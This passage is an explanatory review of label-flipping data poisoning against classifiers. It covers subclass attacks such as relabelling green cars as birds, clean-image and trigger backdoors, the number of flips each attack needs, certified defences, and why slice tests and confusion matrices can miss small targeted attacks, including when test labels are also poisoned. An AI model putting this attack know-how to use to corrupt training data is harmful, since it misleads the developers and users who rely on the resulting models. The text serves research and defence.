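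For the five worst-hit annotated groups, average damage was 9.4%, 14.0% and 19.2% at the three flip rates. For clusters it was 9.4%, 13.2% and 33.5%, so targeting clusters did more damage only at the highest rate. The most vulnerable annotated group was people over 60 in the dataset's category for Latino, Middle Eastern and other faces. The model's accuracy on them fell from 100% to 60% at every flip rate, and the identical drops probably mean that the group had only a few test images. Accuracy on white people aged 30 to 45 fell by 15.2 percentage points.

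The model received only pixels and gender labels, not age or race. The wrong labels still affected these groups more than everyone else, so its features must have separated them to some degree. A car classifier could plausibly separate cars by colour without colour labels too. But age affects much of a face photograph, and networks may separate faces by age more easily than cars by a small patch of paint in a 32-by-32-pixel image.

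### Why larger networks suffered more

Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more decision boundaries specific to individual subpopulations. A small network may have to classify green cars by the features they share with all cars, but a larger one can learn an exception for them from the mislabelled images.

The CIFAR-10 comparison alone cannot establish this. VGG-16 was larger than the small network, but it also had a different design and had been pretrained on ImageNet. It also started with a higher accuracy, so it had more correct predictions to lose.

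The face experiments provide a better comparison, because both models were versions of VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers retrained only the last layer of one, about 8,000 parameters, and all 134 million parameters of the other. At a local flip rate of one half, average damage to the worst five clusters was 13.2% with last-layer retraining and 38.5% with full retraining. Full retraining also raised clean accuracy from 84.6% to 96.3%, but this 12-point difference is too small to explain the 25-point gap in damage. The pattern was the same for a language model on film reviews, where average damage was 2.9% when the researchers retrained only the final layers and 12.9% when they retrained the whole model.

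Both versions of VGG-16 have the same number of layers and parameters, so the difference seems to come from how much of the network can change during training. If only the last layer changes, the feature space stays fixed, and the network can separate green cars only as far as its existing features allow. Training every layer lets the network rearrange the feature space and move the mislabelled group away from the rest. However, at a flip rate of two thirds, the worst face cluster suffered more damage in the version with only the last layer retrained (55.6%) than in the fully retrained one (45.5%).

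### The long-tail account of memorisation

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) offers a theory of why accurate networks learn such exceptions. It treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Bird photographs, for example, show many species, some close up, some in foliage and some in the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so the distribution has a "long tail".

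A learner often cannot predict the label of a rare subpopulation until it has at least one example. If the training set has exactly one, the learner has to memorise its label. Feldman defines the memorisation of a training example as a difference between two probabilities:

memorisation = P(the model gives the example's label when trained with it) − P(the model gives that label when trained without it)

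The value is close to 1 if the model learns the label only because the example is in the training set, and close to 0 if the model would learn the same label from the other examples.

Memorising a single unusual example is useful if it represents a rare subpopulation that will turn up in new data, but not if nothing like it will ever appear again. One example isn't enough to tell which is the case, so a model must memorise both kinds to do well on rare subpopulations, and this includes memorising some examples with wrong labels. According to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare subpopulations during training.

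Feldman calculates how much a learner's error rate rises if it does not memorise. The calculation assumes 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 possible subpopulations, with a standard long-tailed distribution in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are then the only one from their subpopulation. With ten equal classes, the best possible error rate is about 15%, and a learner that fails to fit these examples has an error rate about seven percentage points higher. CIFAR-10 has the same number of training images and classes, but the calculation is theoretical and does not measure how frequent CIFAR-10's subpopulations are.

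A group with only one training example is the most exposed to label flipping. If the dataset contains one purple car, relabelling it as a bird gives a local flip rate of 100%. The model has no other purple car to learn from, so if it treats purple cars as a separate group, it will probably learn the wrong label. If there are 30 green cars and only one is mislabelled, the other 29 still indicate the correct label, and Feldman notes that memorising the wrong one is then unnecessary and can be harmful. If 16 of the 30 are labelled "bird", generalising from similar examples leads the model to predict "bird".

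The model must also carry the wrong label over from the training images to new ones. Feldman uses the term "coupling" when a model's prediction for one member of a subpopulation tends to match its prediction for another. A nearest-neighbour classifier shows coupling clearly because it gives each new image the label of the most similar training image. Feldman also proves coupling for some linear classifiers, if the subpopulations are different enough from one another. The last layers of deep networks share some properties with both types of classifier, so he expects deep networks to show coupling too.

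A separate experiment by Jagielski and colleagues supports that expectation. They used an existing attack that slightly alters training images to make the model misclassify 30 chosen images. It succeeded on 13.4% of the chosen images when all 30 came from one cluster, and on 7.2% when they were random members of one class. However, the attack altered pixels instead of labels, and it failed on most of the chosen images in both cases.

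*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that later experiments on images and text support Feldman's theory. It cautions that related theoretical results may not extend to more typical datasets, and that memorising errors can reduce accuracy when there are many of them. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorisation can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. If wrong labels behave the same way, flipping the labels of green cars might affect predictions for pictures that combine green paint with another unusual feature. However, the paper studies the benefits of memorisation, not attacks.

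The theory fits the results for larger networks. A model that can learn a rare group's correct label can also learn a wrong one, and Jagielski and colleagues use a simplified version of Feldman's model to prove that some learners cannot avoid the attack. Restricting memorisation would presumably weaken a subclass flip, but it can also lower accuracy. Feldman cites results for differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can influence the model. Accuracy on handwritten digits was 98% with this training and 99.2% without it. On photographs of house numbers, which are harder to read, accuracy was 82.7% with it and 92.8% without. According to Feldman, the loss can be disproportionately high for rare groups, which include the ones a subclass flip would target.

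### Features that cut across classes

A subclass flip changes labels only within one class. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes a broader attack, which changes the labels of all images that share some natural feature, whatever their class. In the paper's example, every training photograph taken on a cloudy day carries the attacker's chosen label. A network may learn to associate cloudy weather with that label and apply it to new photographs with grey skies. In the paper's threat model, the wrong labels come from outside labelling companies.

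Relabelling all green objects as birds can give the network an easier rule to learn than a subclass flip does. To classify only green cars as birds, the network must recognise a combination of colour and object. The correct labels on green frogs and green trucks make it less likely to classify everything green as a bird. If the attacker relabels all green objects, those counterexamples disappear and colour alone predicts the wrong label. This requires more flips and affects a wider range of images.

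The experiments gave each CIFAR-10 training image a numerical score based on a small patch in its corner, then labelled the 2,500 images with the highest scores (5%) as "frog". Some of these were frogs already. The high-scoring images were spread fairly evenly over the classes, with slightly more trucks than average, so only about one image in twenty in a typical class had a wrong label, even though every high-scoring image was labelled "frog".

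Of the non-frog test images that naturally had the feature, a ResNet-20 (a fairly small convolutional network) classified 89.9% as frogs, and a small vision transformer classified 62.7% that way. On handwritten digits, the equivalent figure for a simple network was 61.1%. The paper compares these results with a baseline of 10%, the rate expected from random guessing among ten classes. A model trained on clean data would classify far fewer than 10% of non-frog images as frogs, so the true increase was probably larger.

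An ideal learner that could identify the feature exactly would have reached 100%, because no image with the feature had a conflicting label. The shortfall suggests that the network did not perfectly separate images with the feature from those without it. The score has a sharp cut-off, and two nearly identical images can fall on either side of it. A second version of the score made the feature easier to add to other images, but fewer natural images then produced the wrong label. The paper's explanation is that this pattern was harder for the network to learn.

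The attack weakened with fewer flips, although images that naturally had the feature still had a high chance of being misclassified when the attacker changed only 2% of the labels. The paper acknowledges that data augmentation could disrupt the attack. Augmentation randomly alters training images, for example by cropping them, so that the network does not depend on incidental details. A pattern in one corner is especially easy to crop out, but a car's colour would usually survive cropping and mirroring, so these results may understate how durable a feature like green paint is.

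*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce the number of flipped labels an attack needs. Earlier clean-image attacks often needed so many wrong labels that accuracy fell noticeably. This method uses a generative model, a network that learns to produce images, to find natural features that a classifier can learn from very few mislabelled examples. The paper reports successful attacks on six datasets, with clean accuracy falling by less than 1%. The result again suggests that an attack needs fewer wrong labels when its feature is more separable, meaning easier for the network to isolate.

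*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) introduced FLIP, a trigger-based attack that changes only labels and that local majorities do not explain. The attacker selects wrong labels whose combined effect on the model's parameters resembles that of training on images with the trigger. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* repeated the truck-to-deer version on CIFAR-10, using a faint wave pattern across the whole picture as the trigger. None of the training images contained this pattern, yet flipping 3% of the labels made the model classify 99.7% of trucks with the pattern as deer. Its overall accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 92.6% to 89.5%.

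## How many flipped labels each attack needs

If a learner follows the majority label, an attacker has to flip 2,501 of CIFAR-10's car labels to change how it classifies cars. If the learner judges green cars separately, the attacker has to flip only 16 green-car labels to change how it classifies those. Real models need more flips than this in some cases and fewer in others.

### Why some groups are harder to attack

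*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* measured how much the difficulty varies for linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a straight boundary. The researchers generated 1,430 artificial datasets of points on a plane, varying the distance between the classes and the share of random labels. They divided each dataset into 16 clusters and attacked the members of one class in each cluster. They excluded groups that the clean model already misclassified at least half the time, which left 12,317 groups. The attack added specially placed points instead of flipping labels, and stopped once the model misclassified half the group. The researchers measured difficulty as the number of added points divided by the size of the clean training set.

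When the two classes overlapped, almost every group was easy to attack. In one such dataset of 2,000 points, even the hardest group needed only 70 added points, or 3.5% of the dataset size. In a dataset with well-separated classes, groups needed between just over 5% and just under 36%. If that dataset also had 2,000 points, the hardest group would need about 700 added points, although a cluster holds only 125 on average. The threshold of one half does not hold here because a straight boundary cannot bend around one cluster. To misclassify the group, the model must also misclassify points elsewhere, and the correct labels on those points pull the boundary back.

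The researchers compared four possible predictors of how hard a group is to attack. The group's size and the clean model's accuracy and loss on it did not correlate strongly with difficulty. In one dataset, the clean model perfectly classified two groups of similar size at roughly the same distance from the boundary, yet one took twice as many added points to attack. The fourth predictor, a difference in loss, did predict difficulty. To compute it, the researchers took the model with the lowest loss on the clean training data among those that misclassify at least half the group, and subtracted the clean model's loss. A small difference means that a model can misclassify the group and still classify nearly everything else correctly, so the difference measures how well the group meets the separability condition.

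The pattern was the same on 15,682 census records, where the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Attacking the group of women in clerical jobs whom the census listed as "not in family" required adding about 1,100 records, or 7% of the training set. Attacking the group of women in clerical jobs listed as "unmarried" required about 310, or 2%. A group's description is therefore a poor guide to how many labels an attack on it needs.

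A neural network can learn a curved decision boundary, so it should be able to misclassify a small group with less harm to its other predictions. The study did not test a neural network, so its percentages should not be applied to green cars.

### Small groups and large models

*Fragile Giants* reports 1,626 poisoning experiments that changed existing labels and trained neural networks on census records, internet comments and photographs of celebrities. The local flip rates were one half, two thirds and, for the photographs, four fifths.

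Target damage was generally higher for larger models. At a local flip rate of two thirds, the largest model's average target damage exceeded the smallest model's by 89% on the census records, 45% on the comments and 22% on the photographs. At a flip rate of one half, the differences were 82%, 27% and zero.

Group size also mattered, in a way that counts against the 16-flip figure for green cars. Average damage to the smallest groups was only 4% for comments and 9% for photographs, even at the higher flip rates. The researchers conclude that attacks on small groups defined by annotations appear infeasible, and they explain that the model does not carry the wrong labels over to the rest of the group. In the largest groups, damage was severe for every model, and model size made almost no difference.

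Model size mattered most for groups in between. One of these was a group of 314 non-toxic comments that mentioned Buddhism, in a training set of 269,037. Flipping two thirds of the group's labels takes about 209 flips, less than 0.1% of the dataset. These flips lowered the smallest language model's accuracy on the group by 2 percentage points and a medium-sized model's by 82.

The photographs match a subclass flip less closely than the comments do. Their groups were based on hair colour, age, skin tone, beard and build, while the models predicted gender. Most of these groups contain both men and women, so the attack swapped the two labels within the group, and the network had to learn a reversed rule for it. That is harder than learning that green cars are birds. Each comment group lay within one class, as green cars do, but the small ones were still hard to attack.

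Small groups can still be vulnerable, though. On CIFAR-10, Jagielski and colleagues sharply lowered accuracy on clusters of little more than a hundred training images. They built the clusters from the features of a second network, trained on the attacker's own images, and the attacked network probably separated the clusters from other images in a similar way. A group defined by paint colour, such as green cars, doesn't give the attacker this advantage. The green cars also have only 30 training images, while the smallest group of photographs in *Fragile Giants* had 100. Flipping 16 of their labels might not change how the network classifies new green cars at all.

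### Differences between single images

Even within one class, some images are much easier to attack than others. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 100 CIFAR-10 test photographs of planes, one at a time. They tried to make the classifier give each plane each of the nine wrong labels, for 900 attacks in all, and repeated each attack over eight training runs. Each attack altered 1% of the training images, or 500, too slightly for a person to notice, and left their labels unchanged.

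The average success rate was 78.94%, but few attacks had a rate near it. In 58.67% of cases the attack succeeded in all eight runs, and in 17.44% it succeeded in fewer than 40% of runs.

The best simple predictor of the attack's success was how reliably clean models recognised the image. The researchers trained 100 clean networks for 40 epochs each and checked at every epoch whether the network classified the image correctly. Among planes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 most reliably recognised images and 93.83% of the time on the 50 least reliably recognised. It succeeded 22.22% of the time on a car that clean networks recognised in 99.88% of checks. It succeeded 98.61% of the time on a car they recognised in 2.75% of checks, but clean networks were already misclassifying that car almost every time.

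Different measures may explain why these results seem to conflict with the linear study, in which clean accuracy did not predict difficulty. The linear study used one finished model's accuracy on a whole group, while Xu and colleagues followed each image through many training runs. They also tried the finished network's confidence, which did not predict difficulty. Their own measure failed to predict difficulty on a dataset with 200 classes and only 500 training images in each, perhaps because the networks had not learned those classes well.

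If label flips follow the same pattern, the number needed to attack "all cars" or "all green cars" depends on the images in that group that are hardest to get misclassified. An attacker who wants only some errors needs far fewer flips than one who wants every car misclassified, as the threshold formula also predicts.

### A theorem about learners that cannot be defended

Jagielski and colleagues prove that for one type of learner, no automatic defence can prevent a subpopulation attack. They assume a two-class problem in which the data consist of k non-overlapping groups and the learner is given each image's group. They call a learner "locally dependent" if its prediction for a group depends only on the training labels in that group. The learner in their proof also predicts the majority label in each group.

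The attacker adds copies of the smallest group's images with the opposite label, so the learner has two sets of labels for the same images. The data look the same whether the original labels or the added ones are correct. A rule that rejected the wrong labels in one case would therefore reject the correct labels in the other.

The theorem gives two limits on how many points the attacker has to add. One is the average group size, n/k, for n training images in k groups. The smallest group holds at most n/k images, so adding n/k points is enough to match it, and one more breaks the tie. This limit is useful only when there are many groups. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, it is 5,000 points if the groups are the ten classes, but 50 points if there are 1,000 groups.

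The second limit uses w, the smallest group's share of the population from which the training images are drawn. A training set of n images should contain about wn members of that group, and rarely more than 2wn. Fewer than 2wn additions are therefore enough, with probability at least 1 − exp(−wn/2).

For a group that makes up 30 in every 50,000 images:

w = 30 / 50,000 = 0.0006

wn = 0.0006 × 50,000 = 30

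2wn = 60

Under these assumptions, an attacker needs fewer than 60 mislabelled images, or about 0.12% of the training set. The formula gives a chance of e^(−15), about one in three million, that this is too few. The standard form of the underlying inequality, which *Fragile Giants* uses in a similar proof, has wn/3 instead of wn/2 and gives about one in 22,000, so the attack is almost certain to succeed either way.

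The limit is 60 because the attacker cannot see the training set and has to allow for a larger group than expected. An attacker who knew there were exactly 30 green cars would need only 31 additions, or 16 changes to existing labels. *Fragile Giants* extends the theorem to changed labels and to groups of any size. Its version of the theorem also uses the figure 2wn, which for green cars would mean flipping 60 labels in a group of only 30, but the proof only requires flipping more than half the group.

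If the groups are CIFAR-10's ten classes, w is 0.1 and the limit is 10,000 additions. The theorem applies to both attacks in the same way, and the whole-class flip needs more labels only because a class is a larger group than a subclass.

Jagielski and colleagues give reasons why defence may be easier in practice than the theorem implies. A real learning algorithm may not make one decision for a whole group. In their experiments, some groups were hard to attack, and the model kept some accuracy on every group. The theorem also covers only defences that work without human input. A person can see that a green car is not a bird, so with human input the two explanations of the data are no longer equally good. They suggest using a diverse and carefully annotated validation set to provide that input, but building one requires knowing which groups an attacker might choose.

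The assumption that the learner knows the groups is also strong, because a network has to discover them, and the small groups in *Fragile Giants* suggest that it often does not. The theorem therefore shows that no defence can work for every learner and every group, but not whether a particular network would learn the wrong label for green cars.

### The fewest flips that change one prediction

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, study how many training labels an attacker must change to make a two-class linear classifier give a single test image the label the attacker wants. They look for the smallest set of changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and also gives the test image that label. In a set of handwritten digits, they found a 0 for which changing two training labels from 0 to 4 was enough.

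Checking every possible set of labels takes too long because the number of sets grows exponentially with the size of the dataset. The researchers prove that the problem is NP-complete, so an efficient exact method would also solve a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. For small datasets, an optimisation program can still find the exact number. It treats the classifier's parameters as unknowns and minimises the number of training labels that the classifier contradicts, while requiring the classifier to give the desired answer for the test image.

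For larger datasets, Gupta and colleagues calculate lower and upper limits on the number of flips needed. For the lower limit, they divide the training set into parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results. The sum can't exceed the true number, because any classifier that works for the whole dataset also works for each part. For the upper limit, they train a classifier that gives the test image the desired label and count how many of the original training labels it contradicts.

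The table shows averages over test examples for four of the 15 datasets. The last column shows how often a newly trained classifier gave the desired answer after the researchers flipped the labels counted in the upper limit.

| Task | Training examples | Lower limit | Upper limit | Desired answer after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0 or 4 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 17% |
| Letter D or O | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.2 | 55% |
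| Pullover or shirt | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 | 98% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87.2 | 2,542 | 33% |

The two limits were far apart. For pullovers and shirts, the true number could on average be almost anything from zero to 1,390. The limits were more useful for some individual cases. The lower limit was above 500 for about 5% of the census test records, although the median lower limit was zero.

In the results for handwritten digits, flipping the labels counted in the upper limit also often failed to change the prediction. After the flips, some linear classifier fits the new labels and gives the desired answer, but training may produce a different one. The upper limit also includes any labels that a linear classifier would contradict without an attack. Pullovers and shirts look alike in small pictures, so many of the 1,390 may be ordinary errors that the attacker would not have to cause.

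The lower limit holds only if the trained model fits every training label. A model that misfits some training labels could produce the attacker's intended prediction after fewer flips, because it can contradict the remaining labels without the attacker changing them.

Each of these numbers is for a single test image. Changing the prediction for every green car takes at least as many flips as the car whose prediction is hardest to change, because the same set of flips has to work for all of them.

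### Certified defences

Certified defences change how a model trains or predicts so that each prediction is guaranteed to withstand a certain number of flipped labels. If the guarantee is 20, flipping any 20 training labels would not have changed that prediction. The prediction may still be wrong. Gupta and colleagues cite two such methods from 2020, one based on voting and one on random noise.

**Voting.** Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* divides the training set into k parts that do not overlap and trains a separate model on each. The models then vote on each test image. Every training label belongs to one part, so a flipped label can affect only one model. At worst, that model moves its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. If the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, the number of flips the prediction is certain to withstand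 is

(a − b − 1) / 2, rounded down

Suppose a developer divides CIFAR-10 into 250 parts and trains one model on each, and 180 of the models classify a photograph as a car and 40 as a truck. Car leads by 140 votes, so the guarantee covers 69 flips anywhere in the training set.

Each model learns from only 200 images, about 20 of them cars, so it will be much less accurate than a model trained on all 50,000. Voting recovers some of the lost accuracy, but usually not all of it. If only the labels are suspect, the models can recover more by learning features from all the images without their labels. Using fewer parts also improves accuracy but weakens the guarantee. With k parts, the guarantee can cover at most (k − 1)/2 flips, so ten parts can cover at most four.

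Covering 2,501 flips, enough to give wrong labels a majority among the cars, would take at least 5,003 parts. Each part would have fewer than ten images, less than one per class, which is too few to be useful. A useful number of parts can easily cover the 16 flips in a subclass attack.

Rosenfeld and colleagues applied randomised smoothing to label flips. In principle, the developer trains a model many times, randomly changing each label with probability q before each run, and returns the most common prediction. Because the labels are already noisy, a few deliberate changes have little effect on the result.

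A simple version of the guarantee follows from comparing probabilities. In a two-class problem, flipping one label makes any particular set of noisy labels at most (1 − q)/q times more likely. Let p be the share of models that answer "car" before the attack. After r flips, the share answering "bird" is at most

(1 − p) × ((1 − q)/q)^r

Suppose a two-class classifier predicts by majority vote among many models, each trained on a copy of the data in which every label is randomly flipped with probability q. Each label an attacker flips multiplies the share of models that disagree with the majority by at most (1 − q)/q, and the prediction cannot change while that share stays below one half. If 99% of the models answer "car", the guarantee covers nine flips when q is 0.4 but only one when q is 0.1. Tighter bounds on the share give larger guarantees.

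More label noise protects better against a given number of flips, but it lowers accuracy and makes the models less likely to agree. At q = 0.5 the labels contain no information. Training a large network thousands of times takes a lot of compute, so the method suits models that need much less, such as a linear classifier on top of fixed image features.

**Exact certification.** Gupta and colleagues' optimisation program finds the exact number of flips needed for small linear problems. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues extended exact certification to neural networks in a paper for the 2025 ICLR conference. They replace the trained network with an approximation that applies when its layers are very wide, then search for the worst set of flips. This checks an existing model instead of changing how it trains, so it takes computing time but doesn't reduce accuracy. But the guarantee is exact only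 for the approximation, and they tested it on classifying points in networks of linked data, not photographs.

### Whether guarantees cover rare groups

A certified defence can give strong guarantees for most cars but not for green cars. Researchers usually measure these defences by the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly with a guarantee of at least a given size. CIFAR-10's test set probably has about six green cars among its 10,000 images. If all six lost their guarantees, the reported share would fall by 0.06 percentage points.

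For a model that learns about green cars from their own labels, the guarantee is necessarily small. Suppose the model classifies new green cars as "car" when all 30 training labels are "car", with a guarantee of r₁ flips, and as "bird" when all 30 are "bird", with a guarantee of r₂ flips. If r₁ + r₂ were 30 or more, both guarantees would cover some mixture of the two labels, and the model would have to predict "car" and "bird" at once. The two guarantees can therefore add up to at most 29. If the model treats the two labels alike, each guarantee is at most 14 flips, and no better certification method can raise that limit.

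Randomised smoothing can guarantee predictions against far more flips in common groups than in rare ones. Suppose a learner follows the majority label within a group and q is 0.4. With 5,000 noisy car labels, the majority is almost never wrong, and the simple inequality above guarantees the prediction against roughly 250 flips. With 30 noisy green-car labels, the majority is wrong about 14% of the time, and the guarantee covers three flips.

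Voting can do better for green cars, but only because most of the models are trained without their labels. With 250 parts, the 30 green cars appear in at most 30 of them, so at least 220 models never see one. If those models can still recognise green cars from training on other cars, flipping all 30 labels will not change the result. They may well be able to, since colour is a minor difference.

Voting would not work for a rare group that looks unlike the rest of its class. If the training set contained 30 amphibious cars, which look more like ships, the 220 models trained without one would probably vote "ship", and the guarantee would then apply to a wrong answer. A model has to memorise such groups, according to Feldman's theory, and voting prevents this.

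A developer who wants to know whether a guarantee covers green cars has to calculate it for green cars specifically.

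## What tests of the trained model reveal

Developers usually judge a finished classifier by its accuracy on test images, and an attack on a small group barely changes that figure.

### Overall accuracy

If an attack damages only one group, its effect on overall accuracy is

fall in overall accuracy = group's share of the test set × fall in the group's recall

Cars make up a tenth of CIFAR-10's test images. If a classifier recognised every car before the attack and recognises none afterwards, overall accuracy falls by 10 percentage points, which a developer would probably notice. If it misclassifies only the green cars, of which the test set has roughly six, accuracy falls by about 0.06 points. That is less than the variation due to chance, since a classifier with a long-run accuracy of 95% could easily score anywhere from 94.6% to 95.4% on a test set of 10,000 images.

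A whole-class flip can also go unnoticed when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes of equal size, misclassifying every example of one class lowers overall accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. A flip can also go unnoticed when the class is a small part of an unequal dataset, such as the trucks in *Poisoned Acoustics*.

When Jagielski and colleagues attacked clusters of CIFAR-10 images, most of the new errors were outside the attacked cluster. A subclass flip may therefore reduce overall accuracy more noticeably through its side effects than through its intended effect. But the developer would have to know how accurate the model would have been without the attack to notice the drop.

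### Recall and the confusion matrix

A confusion matrix breaks the same test results down by class. It has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each cell counts the images with that combination. Each row also gives the recall for its class. The table shows an example row for cars, with invented but plausible counts for the clean model.

| Model | Classified as car | As truck | As bird | As another class | Recall |
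|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 950 | 30 | 2 | 18 | 95.0% |
| After a whole-class flip | 50 | 10 | 935 | 5 | 5.0% |
| After a green-car flip | 944 | 30 | 8 | 18 | 94.4% |

A whole-class flip is obvious in the confusion matrix, and the row for the flipped class also shows which label the attacker chose. The flip is detectable even with 1,000 classes, although someone has to check the recall of every class to find it. If each class has 50 test images, a fall from 40 recognised images to two or three is far too large to be chance. A flip between similar classes is harder to interpret, because a classifier that mistakes many trucks for cars may just be inaccurate.

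The green-car flip lowers the recall of "car" by 0.6 points, but chance alone can easily move it by more than one point. The number of cars classified as "bird" is a better clue. If a clean model would make this error twice on average, eight or more would occur by chance in only about one in 900 tests. However, the confusion matrix has 90 cells for wrong answers, and a developer without a clean model does not know that this one should contain about two. If the attacker chose "truck" as the target label instead, the number of cars classified as "truck" would rise from 30 to 36, which is well within normal variation.

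Looking at the images is more informative than counting them. Six of the eight cars in the "bird" cell were green, which is visible in the photographs but not in the count.

### Testing green cars separately

A slice is a group of images that share some feature, and a developer who suspects an attack on green cars can measure the error on that slice alone. Six images are enough to reveal a collapse. If the classifier normally misclassifies 5% of green cars, the probability of three or more errors among the six is

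1 − (0.95⁶ + 6 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵ + 15 × 0.05² × 0.95⁴) ≈ 0.002

or about 0.2%. A successful attack would usually cause more errors than that. If it raised the error rate on green cars to 80%, the six test images would include at least three errors 98% of the time.

The calculation depends on how often the clean model misclassifies green cars. If they were unusually hard to recognise and that rate were 20%, three or more errors would occur about 10% of the time without any attack.

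The test also assumes that the developer chose the slice in advance. Someone who searches 1,000 slices of this size, all with a normal error rate of 5%, should expect about two false alarms. The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy, divides the accepted chance of a false alarm by the number of slices tested. Keeping the overall chance below 5% then requires a chance below 0.005% for each slice, which raises the threshold to at least five errors out of six. At that threshold, the test is more likely to miss real attacks. It would detect an attack only 66% of the time if the slice's error rate were 80%, and only 11% of the time if it were 50%.

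*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) compares several corrections on census records and also describes Bonferroni as too conservative. It favours alpha-investing, which exploits the fact that the slices tested first are the most likely to have real problems. For photographs, a developer could instead accept the two false alarms and collect new images for every flagged slice. On 50 new photographs of green cars, a normal classifier would make two or three errors, while one with a 50% error rate would make about 25.

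### Searching for slices nobody has named

Slice discovery is meant for developers who have no particular group in mind. As *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) describes it, the developer supplies a trained model and a set of labelled images held back from training. The algorithm returns groups of images. The images in each group should have something in common, and the model should have a high error rate on them.

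*FailureAtlas* (2025) distinguishes two approaches. One clusters images in a feature space and then describes the clusters in words. The other tags the images with attributes such as colour or background, by hand or with a model that handles both images and text, and then groups the images by tag. If "green" is a tag, the second approach amounts to testing green cars directly.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a widely used version of the clustering approach. It uses CLIP, a network trained on captioned images that gives a picture and a matching description similar lists of numbers. The method groups test images that have similar CLIP lists, labels and predictions. One such group might be green cars that the classifier classifies as birds. To name a group, the method averages its lists, subtracts the average for its class and finds the phrase whose list is closest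 to the result. Subtracting the average for "car" should leave whatever sets these cars apart, such as their colour.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) applies the same subtraction to every image before clustering, so that the clusters reflect an object's surroundings more than the object. A vision-language model then describes a collage of each cluster in five words. The clusters can include correctly classified images, so the developer can see how often the classifier fails in each setting.

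Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases, each with a known high-error group. It found the group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Using the classifier's own feature space instead of CLIP's gave worse results, especially for groups that were rare or had wrong labels. This could matter for a poisoned classifier, whose feature space may place green cars among the birds. Using the cells of the confusion matrix as slices did much worse than Domino for rare and mislabelled groups in ordinary photographs.

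In some of these cases, the researchers mislabelled part of one subclass, which resembles a subclass flip. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compares Domino with three other methods on 248 such cases, all based on ImageNet photographs. One of the three is the paper's own method, MCSD, which links each image to its ten nearest neighbours in CLIP's feature space and then looks for a set of images with high loss and many links between them. The table shows the share of each method's top-ranked images that belonged to the mislabelled subclass.

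| Method | Among the top 10 images | Among the top 25 images |
|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 60.6% | 57.4% |
| Domino | 51.7% | 50.0% |
| Spotlight | 43.2% | 40.9% |
| PlaneSpot | 29.4% | 27.8% |

If six out of ten images came from the right subclass, a person could probably work out what they had in common. But the methods look for groups larger than the six green cars in CIFAR-10's test set. MCSD sets the slice size in advance, at 1% of the images if there are 5,000 or more and 5% if there are fewer. On this test set that means 100 images, of which at most six could be green cars. Eyuboglu and colleagues ran Spotlight with a minimum of 2%, or 200 images. Searching only the 1,000 cars would help, since MCSD would then return 50 images.

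Smaller slices may not solve the problem. Yu and colleagues tested different slice sizes on photographs of blond people. When the slice held 5% of the images, about eight of each image's ten nearest neighbours were also in the slice, but at 0.5% only one was. Some of that fall is inevitable, because a smaller slice contains fewer images that could be neighbours, but it also suggests that the method was collecting unrelated errors.

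Results also vary widely between benchmarks. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, compared several methods on four datasets where the classifier failed because of misleading backgrounds, rare combinations of features and similar problems. On the same top-ten measure, Domino scored between 41% and 86%, Spotlight never exceeded 25%, and their own method scored between 78% and 100%. Their method requires a classifier that first predicts concepts a person can understand, such as "blonde hair", and then predicts the class from those concepts, so each training image needs concept labels. It could name colour only if colour were among the labelled concepts, in which case the developer could pick out the green cars without slice discovery. The method also gives very small slices a lower priority, since some reflect random errors.

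*DEXTER* (2025) starts from the classifier instead of the test images. It searches for words that describe what most strongly activates each class, then uses CLIP to find images that match those words. In principle, this could turn up "green car" as a description of the "bird" class, but the experiments looked for groups such as blond men and birds on unusual backgrounds, not mislabelled subclasses.

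A slice found by one of these methods is only a hypothesis. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) points out that a classifier that fails on a discovered slice often does not fail on the full group the slice seems to represent. An algorithm might return three misclassified green cars and leave out 40 that the classifier recognised. To detect such omissions, *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) also measures how much of the true group a slice covers. A developer should find all the green cars in the test set and measure the error on them before concluding that someone has attacked that group.

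### When the test labels are wrong too

All these tests compare the model's predictions with the test labels. A test or validation set from the same poisoned source as the training data also contains the attacker's labels.

Suppose the attacker labelled every green car "bird", including the six in the test set. The poisoned model classifies those six as birds and scores six out of six, whereas a clean model would score zero. Overall accuracy, recall, the confusion matrix and the slice test all show nothing wrong, and slice discovery finds no errors.

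A partial flip is easier to detect. If the attacker flipped about half of the green-car labels, about three of the six test images are labelled "bird" and the other three "car". A model that gives the same answer for all six gets about three wrong, which is enough to fail the slice test. More generally, if a share r of the group has the wrong label, such a model has a measured error of r if it answers "car" and 1 − r if it answers "bird". The error is low only if the attacker flipped very few or nearly all of the labels.

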